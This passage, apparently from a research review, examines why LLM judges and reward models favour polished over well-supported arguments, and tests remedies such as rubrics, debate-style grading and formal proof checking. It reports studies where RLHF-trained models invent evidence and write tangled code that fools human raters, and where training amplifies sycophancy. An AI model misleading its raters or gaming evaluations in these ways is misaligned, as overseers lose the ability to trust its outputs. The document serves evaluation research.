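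Giving facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also counted checkable claims. On average, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had been through their developers' own training.

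A count of checkable claims measures neither polish nor cogency. The clumsy letter to the council, which makes the better argument, contains several such claims, and the polished one contains none. But a third letter could include the year the town was founded, the width of Mill Street and the number of cars in the country, which might all be true and easy to check, without giving the council any reason to lower the limit. Fact-checking that letter would test whether its premises were acceptable, but not whether they were relevant or sufficient. The experiments did not measure those two parts of cogency.

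Accuracy often fell when persuasion rose. Overall, an automated fact-checker that had agreed well with professionals rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when its instructions were to use facts and 78 per cent with other strategies. It made more than 25 claims per conversation in the first case and fewer than 10 in the second. Taking 25 and 10 as round numbers, we get:

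| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use facts | 25 × 0.62 = 15.5 | 25 × 0.38 = 9.5 |
| Other strategies | 10 × 0.78 = 7.8 | 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 |

A participant in the first group would have read about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. Whether that left them better informed depends on whether they could tell the true claims from the false ones.

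The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

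### Models against expert persuaders

These experiments compared models with each other. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared in advance. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

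The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and they only tied with debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued. If the models' advantage came mainly from polish, some of it should have survived in the shorter replies. Confident wording does not explain the advantage either. The models used fewer emphatic words than people but also hedged less, and adjusting for both did not reduce their lead.

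The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so this experiment alone cannot show that the claims mattered most. In a separate analysis, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. But more claims could persuade in several ways. Each one might add some support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular reader cares about. Readers might also take the number of claims itself as a sign of a strong case. It would then work much as polish does, by making an argument look sound.

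The findings on accuracy make it doubtful that participants weighed the evidence carefully. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). However, few people can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, and believing a plausible false statistic is a different mistake from ignoring statistics.

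Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy with that of human persuaders, which most of the other studies did not do. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate, so persuasive models don't necessarily get their facts wrong more often than people do. All of the models in the opinion experiments were instructed to provide information, so their conversations may contain many more claims than the same models would make without that instruction.

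Five to ten months later, most of the persuasion had worn off. Among the participants who returned, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the models had succeeded mainly by overwhelming their readers, their effect should have shrunk by a larger proportion than the human persuaders' did. It did not, which is some evidence that participants responded to more than the number of claims.

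## Training data, familiar wording and human raters as causes

A model's preference for polished arguments could come from the labels in its training data, from its familiarity with certain wording, or from human raters who like polish and pass that preference on. There is causal evidence that labels matter, because researchers have deliberately changed them and seen models' preferences change as a result. The evidence for familiarity is almost entirely correlational. Experiments show that rhetoric sways human judges, but nobody has convincingly shown that trained models acquire this weakness from them.

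### From a slight imbalance to a fixed rule

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models favour five features of a text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Jargon and formatting are matters of polish, but a vague answer also gives less support. One vague rewrite says that exercise "supports health" instead of saying that it reduces a particular kind of fat and therefore the risk of diabetes.

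The researchers made matched pairs of answers with the double rewrite from *RATE*, in which a language model adds a feature such as jargon to an answer and then removes it. In their example, jargon turns a plain sentence about blood pressure into a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

Three people compared the texts in each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority preference counted. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then compared the same kinds of pairs. The researchers calculated two figures for each feature:

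skew = pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's / all pairs

Suppose a model prefers the version with jargon in 7 pairs out of 10, a skew of 70 per cent, and people prefer it in 3. If those 3 pairs are among the model's 7, the model and people disagree on the other 4, so miscalibration is 40 per cent. If the model's choices are unrelated to people's, we would expect them to disagree on 58 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

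For the reward models, miscalibration was above 50 per cent for both jargon and vagueness, so choosing at random would have matched people's preferences more often. It was only about 15 per cent for lists, because people liked lists too. The LLM judges disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They also preferred the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The method may inflate some of these figures, because people could declare a tie and the formula counts anything other than a majority for the altered version as a preference for the plain one.

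Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and omits the more important difference, their opposite signs.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, when only one response used lists, the labels favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent, a slight imbalance that would be hard to distinguish from an even split with fewer than about 500 such pairs.

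The labels favour jargon even though people disliked it in the matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because, in ordinary data, features like jargon occur together with others that nobody has controlled for. For example, a doctor's answer to a medical question will probably contain more technical terms than a layperson's, and a rater may choose it because it is right. The label records only which answer the rater chose. If technical terms are easier for a reward model to detect than medical knowledge, the model can learn to reward the terms.

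Even a reward model that learned the imbalance in the labels exactly could show a much larger skew. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 54.4 per cent corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points, for the response with jargon. This bonus hardly matters when one answer is much better than the other, but when two versions differ only in jargon, the version with jargon always scores higher. The skew would then be 100 per cent, because skew counts which version scores higher and ignores the margin. Some of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 could therefore arise without the reward model exaggerating the imbalance in the labels.

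Training a second model against the reward can enlarge the effect again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a model against a reward learned from people's preferences. Their subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any feature of a response. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each response as follows:

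new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, meaning how far it lets the model move from its original behaviour to increase its reward. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers use jargon, and jargon affects the reward only by adding the bonus of 0.18. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of jargon by (0.544 / 0.456)^10, or about 5.8. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.46, so about 59 per cent of answers use jargon after training.

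A reward that favours jargon also makes it more common without further training if a developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each of eight answers has a 20 per cent chance of containing jargon and they are otherwise equally good, an answer with jargon is chosen 1 − 0.8^8, or 83 per cent, of the time. Real answers differ in other ways that affect the reward, so the increase would usually be smaller.

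Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training, a behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it score higher on average. Under strong training, a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. This kind of training amplifies behaviour the model already shows sometimes, so a model that never used jargon would not start using it. The prior-belief effect in Tulu 3, which grew during preference training, may be another case of this amplification.

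### Changing the labels on purpose

The imbalance in the Skywork labels and the similar preference in reward models trained on them could still be a coincidence, particularly since all four models had the same training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this link experimentally in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of response pairs that differed only in that formatting, with the formatted response labelled as better. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

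| Biased pairs added (per cent) | Reward model prefers bold text (per cent) | Reward model prefers lists (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70 | 88.0 | 77.5 |

Zhang and colleagues chose how many biased pairs to add, so the rise in each column must be an effect of the labels. They also used several of these reward models to train Llama 3 8B by direct preference optimisation. All the resulting models used more bold text and lists than before, including the one whose reward model was trained without added pairs. This last result fits the analysis of small leanings above.

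The added pairs were much cleaner than ordinary data because their responses differed only in formatting, and the formatted response was preferred every time. In the Skywork sample, jargon was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, and the responses also differed in many other ways. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels can create a preference for formatting, but not how much of the preference in existing models came from their labels. Some of it must have another source, since the reward model still slightly preferred bold text when no bold text was left in the data. That model was built on a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already put through preference training.

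Bharadwaj and colleagues changed training data in the other direction, to remove a preference. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, which remained the rejected one. After further training on these pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

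| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The improvement in vagueness is the most relevant to how well claims are supported, because a reward model that scores specific claims above broad ones at least favours texts that contain something to check. Training against lists and flattery moved the reward models further from human preferences, because they had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often. The new pairs teach a model to penalise a feature, but not to judge when a list helps the reader or whether a technical term adds anything.

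### Familiar wording

Language models might also favour polished text simply because it resembles what they have read. Perplexity measures this resemblance. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T])

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

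A preference for low perplexity could penalise evidence as well as bad prose. Most models could easily predict how "Safe streets are the foundation of a thriving" continues, but nothing in the clumsy letter would let them predict that Mill Street had 14 crashes before the change and 6 after. These figures make the letter the better argument, but they also raise its perplexity, as its spelling mistakes do.

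In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that model judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

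The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer in each group. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people. For most judges, whether they had written the answer themselves made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar.

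The researchers did not vary the perplexity of the answers, so something that goes with low perplexity may have influenced the judges. Comparing the judges with people helps, because people should also have favoured familiar answers if those were simply better, but people and models may differ in what they can assess. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high perplexity may mark a subject that the judge does not fully understand. Marking down an answer for that reason would be a different mistake from marking it down for unusual phrasing. The judges were also old, mostly small open models from 2023 with a few versions of Llama 2 and 3. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for its own answers.

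Later tests suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether a response met specific criteria, such as whether a program would pass a given test. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge has no preference for itself, while a judge that wrongly passes 30 per cent of its own failures and 20 per cent of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5.

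If familiarity fully explained judges' favouritism towards their own work, the ratio should fall to 1 when the texts are equally familiar. Among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, it was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medical advice. The match was rough, since a judge's own texts may be the most familiar ones even within that quarter, and 1.03 is already close to 1. For programming, the judge's ability to recognise its own work predicted the ratio better. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs. This is also a correlation, and it concerns only favouritism towards a judge's own work, so a judge could still separately prefer familiar prose by any writer.

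Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so the judges saw no text that any of the models had written. The models then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Chae and colleagues found no preference for a judge's own sets (a difference of 0.003 points) after adjusting for set quality and judge severity and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

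That result fits the familiarity hypothesis quite well, since the preference disappeared along with the wording. It would also fit any other explanation based on how a text is written. In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges gave sets labelled as their own scores about 0.4 points higher, whoever had made the selection. Because the researchers controlled the labels, the effect is causal, and familiar wording cannot account for it. The effect requires the judge to know or suspect who the author is, which most judging prompts do not reveal.

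Familiarity also fails to explain all of the preference for English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question in two different languages. Most of the judges tended to favour the English answer, whether or not it was right. For one of them, M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation between relative perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. Judges also treated answers in different languages differently when their perplexity was equal, and language explained most beyond perplexity when the language had little text online, as with Yoruba. However, the perplexity estimates are noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

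These findings agree with Wan and colleagues' earlier result that perplexity had only small and inconsistent effects on which web page a model followed. A causal test would have to change only familiarity. For instance, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a judge on the same neutral material, phrased differently for each copy, then ask both to compare the same new texts written in each phrasing. If familiarity matters, the copies should prefer different texts.

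Perplexity is also partly related to quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell when the text was either very predictable or very unpredictable. The paper itself found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge. If this holds generally, the predictability of a model's writing is poor evidence of how much it will favour predictable writing as a judge.

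### Human raters and what they can check

Preference labels often come from people, so if presentation sways the raters, models trained on those labels could learn the same bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical changes to one side of a debate moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

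Zhang and colleagues also compared the responses that people and GPT-4 had preferred in existing datasets. Both tended to choose longer responses with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but the tendency was usually stronger in GPT-4. On average, the responses people preferred were 20 per cent longer than the ones they rejected, while those GPT-4 preferred were 36 per cent longer. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so these results are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that people's tastes could explain some of a model's preferences, such as the one for lists, but not all of them. The preference for jargon is a clearer exception, because people disliked jargon when the responses were otherwise the same.

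A more serious concern is that raters may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. If so, a model can earn more reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models from 2023 on two tasks, writing programs and answering questions about long stories with arguments for the answers. People judged whether the models' outputs from before and after training were correct, with at most 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program.

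| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong results accepted before training (per cent) | Wrong results accepted after training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models still invented evidence for wrong answers, but people found it more convincing than before, and one rater cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments also contradicted themselves less often and contained subtler fallacies. Only some of this is strictly polish, because an invented statistic appears to be a premise. Training made the programs more convincing by making them harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on a few simple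 tests, which the faulty programs passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had become unanswerable, so the model being trained could rarely find the right answer. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so the reward could not depend on whether an argument was true to the story. Chandna and colleagues also found that their trained copies gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 per cent of questions.

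They then repeated the training for one of the two story set-ups, with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a reasoning step before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas originally it had stayed around 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased, so the missing text cannot be the only reason for the original result.

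Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows that standard training does so. The experiment's set-up is unrealistic but may still resemble some real cases, since a rater who cannot follow a proof, or has no access to the crash records for Mill Street, is much like a reward model that has not seen the story. The new experiment suggests that when a reward can depend on the facts, a model may gain more by getting them right. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted the retrained model's wrong answers, 28 per cent of the total, more readily than before.

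## Tested ways to make models judge and argue on the merits

A new prompt or grading method can make a model judge less sensitive to polish, better at detecting bad reasoning, or more likely to agree with people. Agreement with people is less useful than the other two, because people also favour good prose. Most tests of remedies measure only one of these changes. For instance, retraining reward models on counterexamples weakened their preference for jargon and vagueness but hardly changed their scores on a general test.

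### Reasoning first and judging twice

*Judging the Judges* tried several simple remedies on the five judges whose preferences for markdown and padding it had measured. One prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and another for marks on five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. The swap method ran each comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. A combined method used all three. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on LLMBar, where the worse response often has the more polished tone.

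| Judge | Plain prompt | Step by step | General criteria | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning never lowered a score, but only Claude's 13-point gain was statistically significant. Some of that gain may come from calling fewer ties, which always count as errors on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, Claude called a tie in 24 per cent of pairs with the plain prompt and in 4 per cent when it reasoned first. If its ties were as common on LLMBar, picking a winner at random in the pairs it no longer called ties would have added about 10 points. Ties were probably rarer there, since LLMBar's pairs are more clear-cut.

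Swapping lowers the score for a similar reason. Suppose the order of the answers decides the verdict on 22 pairs in 100. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, about 11 of those verdicts will be right by luck. Swapping turns all 22 into ties, so the score falls by 11 points, as GPT-4o's did. The judge is no worse at comparing answers, and the ties are useful because they show which verdicts depend on the order.

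On MT-Bench, where the human verdicts include many ties, the swap method slightly raised every judge's agreement with people. The combined method raised agreement most, taking Claude's from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent. But it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama less accurate on LLMBar, so the method that most improves agreement with people can do worst on conflict pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on the preference for polish. It reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. But it moved GPT-4o from near indifference to padding (−0.04) to a clear preference for it (+0.26), and it removed Claude's slight preference for the shorter version. This may be because a judge that lists what each answer contains gives the longer one credit for more items. These runs date from the first half of 2025, and newer models often reason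 before answering without being asked. Telling a judge what to ignore is not a dependable alternative, because the instruction to judge rhetoric alone did not remove the prior-belief effect.

### Giving the grader a solution to compare

A general criterion such as accuracy doesn't specify what a particular proof needs. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro that information. Their system groups known solutions to a problem by approach and selects one from the group closest to the proof being graded. It divides 7 points among that solution's main ideas to make a rubric, then checks the proof against both the solution and the rubric.

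They measured agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

Giving 6 points to a proof that deserves 0 therefore counts 36 times as much as a one-point error. The table shows the results for model-written solutions to 2025 competition problems and for 90 proofs that Gemini itself wrote for problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

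| Grader receives | Weighted kappa, 2025 competitions | Weighted kappa, Olympiad proposals | Average error, 2025 competitions (points) | Average error, Olympiad proposals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proof | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| A similar solution | 0.42 | 0.55 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| A solution and a rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| A solution and a rubric based on milestones | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.20 |

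Without the solution and rubric, the grader assigned points poorly. Its error was larger than the 1.87 that would have come from giving every proof in the 2025 set the average grade. It could already tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to proofs that had achieved nothing. The solution and rubric mainly helped it recognise how little a weak proof had established. Averaging repeated grades brought no consistent benefit for most versions of the grader, so extra computation does not explain the improvement.

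Mahdavi and colleagues' result is evidence that models assessed reasoning better, but because the study did not vary the writing, it does not show that the effect of polished writing shrank. Their method also works only on problems that somebody has already solved.

### Adding up points for a broken proof

A rubric can mislead a grader. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026). This produced 48 test solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7. Because they all derive from correct solutions, their writing varies much less than their soundness.

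One problem asks for a proof that a group of people can share a circle of cupcakes so that everyone gets a portion they value enough. The official solution matches people with stretches of neighbouring cupcakes using Hall's theorem, a standard result on when such a matching exists. One test solution contains a planted error: it matches people with single cupcakes instead. Someone might value no single cupcake enough, so the theorem no longer helps, and all the steps that depend on the matching fail. The experts gave this proof 0.

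Gemini 3 Pro graded the proof 16 times using the official solution and rubric, and its most common grade was 6. It deducted points for the error under "Defining a graph", the rubric item for setting up the matching, but gave full credit for the two later items on the grounds that the proof treated the cupcakes correctly from that point on. It graded each item independently. The later steps contained the right theorem and outline, so they looked like part of a correct proof.

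The remedy, MABGrader, makes the model argue for every possible grade. In eight separate calls, the model assumes that the grade is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, and writes the best defence of that grade. The same model then scores how well each defence holds up against the proof. A standard algorithm for dividing effort among uncertain options, known as a multi-armed bandit, decides which defence to score next. It chooses the one with the highest

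priority = average score so far + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round, n is how many scores the defence already has, and scores run from 0 to 1. After eight rounds, each defence has one score. If the defence of grade 0 scored 1 and the defence of grade 6 scored 0, their priorities in round nine are about 1.52 and 0.52, so the model scores the defence of grade 0 again. Each new score lowers that defence's bonus, which gives close rivals a turn.

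MABGrader gave the cupcake proof a grade of 0. The argument for 0 was that a valid theorem earns nothing when the proof applies it to the wrong matching. The argument for 6 relied on the claim that the student had silently corrected the mistake, which the text did not support.

Across all 48 solutions, Gemini's average overrating fell from 1.38 points to 0.34, and weighted kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The kappa between two of the experts was 0.76. Taking a majority vote of 16 ordinary grades did not help, because voting removes only random errors, and on 38 of the solutions the 16 grades agreed, repeating the same mistake.

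Part of the improvement, however, comes from stricter grading. On another problem, Gemini gave full marks to a proof that deserved 5 because it treated an algebraic error as a typing slip. The defences of 5 and 7 both received the top score, and MABGrader chose 5 only because it settles ties in favour of the lower grade. Qwen3.5 27B overrated proofs by an average of 1.81 points without the method and underrated them by 0.98 with it. Most of Qwen's gain in kappa also did not require the bandit, since scoring every defence five times gave 0.56. The bandit reached 0.57 with fewer scores.

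Weaker graders did worse with a rubric than without one. Kimi K2.5 gave another flawed cupcake proof an average of 0.7 points when it saw only the problem and the proof. With the official solution and rubric, it gave the same proof 7 points every time. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that such models award points when they find the rubric's terms in a proof. If so, a rubric would make them more sensitive to technical vocabulary, which is part of polish. ProofGrader made similar mistakes on proofs that only looked complete.

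Training on flawed proofs may help such models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on 200 proofs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors, then tested it on ProofBench, where the errors had not been planted. When the model had a reference solution and marking scheme, the average amount by which it overrated proofs fell from 1.11 points to 0.15. Without them, it fell from 1.98 to 0.93.

### Rubrics or direct comparison

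Mathematicians largely agree about what a complete proof needs, but lawyers can defend different answers to the same question. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether to grade legal answers against a rubric or compare them in pairs.

Most of the evidence for rubrics comes from exams. In a study of German law exams, adding a sample solution and marking scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with the examiners, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, however. On four final exams at US law schools, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not.

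The best evidence for comparing answers rather than scoring them against a rubric comes from JudgmentBench, where practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 legal tasks. A model had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' ranking from pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. GPT-5.4 also agreed more closely with the lawyers' rankings when it compared answers (0.38) than when it used the rubric (0.20).

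Nagl points out that the prompts changed every aspect of the answers together. A judge that looked only at the prose could therefore have ranked them correctly, so the result doesn't show that comparing answers is a better way to find the sounder one. The exam studies measure only agreement with examiners, so they don't show that rubrics reduce the polish effect. Even with a rubric, GPT-4o passed the three judgments that the Polish committee had failed.

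Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams, for reasons other than accuracy. A student who is told only that another script was preferred has no reasons to contest, and a ranking changes when different people take the exam. These objections apply to comparing scripts without a rubric. On the US exams, comparing scripts with the rubric at hand did about as well as marking each one separately, so an examiner could combine comparison with a rubric.

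The right treatment of a dependent error also differs between fields. Under German examination law, an examiner may not penalise a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. Giving the cupcake proof credit for its later steps would be a serious mistake in mathematics, but an examiner marking a German law exam is legally required to do something similar. The rubric therefore has to state whether an error invalidates the steps that follow from it.

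### Training a model on its own verdicts

If a judge can recognise good arguments, its verdicts might also help train a model to write them. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 4B, a small model from Google, and 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, considering logic, rhetoric and the handling of objections. Its overall preferences were used as the training reward.

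| Test | Before training (per cent) | After training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a situation | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. It also accepted the user's framing more often, and a larger model's scoring of the same replies confirmed this. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. They found a similar pattern when they put four chosen worked examples in the prompt, with no training. This cut the changes of verdict to 2.1 per cent but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0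 per cent.

The arguments also used "must" and "should" more often, partly because the answers grew longer, and the reward favoured such words above every other feature the researchers measured. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. A writer can give reasons and concede objections without these words, but the arguments seem to have become more confident in tone rather than better supported.

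By the model's own ratings, however, the reward had most closely followed how well an argument handled objections, and had followed rhetoric least. But confident prose may have raised the model's ratings for substance too, as may have happened in *JudgeProfile*. No person rated the new arguments, and the researchers trained only one small model, so a stronger or independent judge might produce better results. Earlier training by Mouchel and colleagues had the narrower aim of reducing fallacies, and GPT-4 did find fewer of them afterwards.

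### Checking a proof without reading the prose

In mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning directly. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the writer states the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Comments, tone and layout don't affect the result. This is the only remedy here that completely removes the effect of polish and also detects every invalid step.

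Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, since a correct proof of an easier claim would also pass. Mahdavi and colleagues say that there is relatively little formal mathematics to learn from and that people find formal proofs harder to read.

A more basic limit is that most arguments cannot be formalised in a way that settles whether they are good. One could put the clumsy letter about speed limits into this form:

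> If crashes fall further on a street with a new lower limit than on a similar street without one, the lower limit prevents crashes. Crashes fell by eight on Mill Street and by one on Church Street. So the lower limit prevents crashes.

A program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But the council's real doubt is whether two streets are enough evidence. The first premise assumes they are, and the program doesn't check whether premises are true. The polished letter could pass the same check if it included the premise that a lower limit always makes a town safer.

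De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic solver to select their dilemmas. The solver checked whether a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. It could not determine which duty should prevail, the question the arguments were about.

### How to test a judge

Anyone who plans to use an LLM judge can test it with the four kinds of letter from the speed limit example to measure how much polish and support each affect its judgments.

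1. Choose many questions of the kind the judge will face. For each one, write a well-supported argument and a thin argument for the same conclusion, at about the same length.
2. Produce a polished and a rough version of each. Ask someone who knows the subject to confirm that the polishing added and removed no reasons, and that the supported argument really is the better supported.
3. Vary the conclusion between questions, so that about half the sets argue for something the judge accepts and half for something it rejects. Report the two halves separately as well as together.
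4. Ask which argument gives better reasons for its conclusion, not which is "better" or "stronger".
5. Compare the texts in pairs, in both orders, and repeat each comparison at least three times to allow for order bias and random changes.

Suppose the judge produces these results, where a tie counts as half a win for each text. The gap is the difference in Bradley–Terry scores, ln(share / (1 − share)).

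| Comparison | Share won by the text named first (per cent) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Polished against rough, both supported | 80 | 1.39 |
| Polished against rough, both thin | 84 | 1.66 |
| Supported against thin, both polished | 70 | 0.85 |
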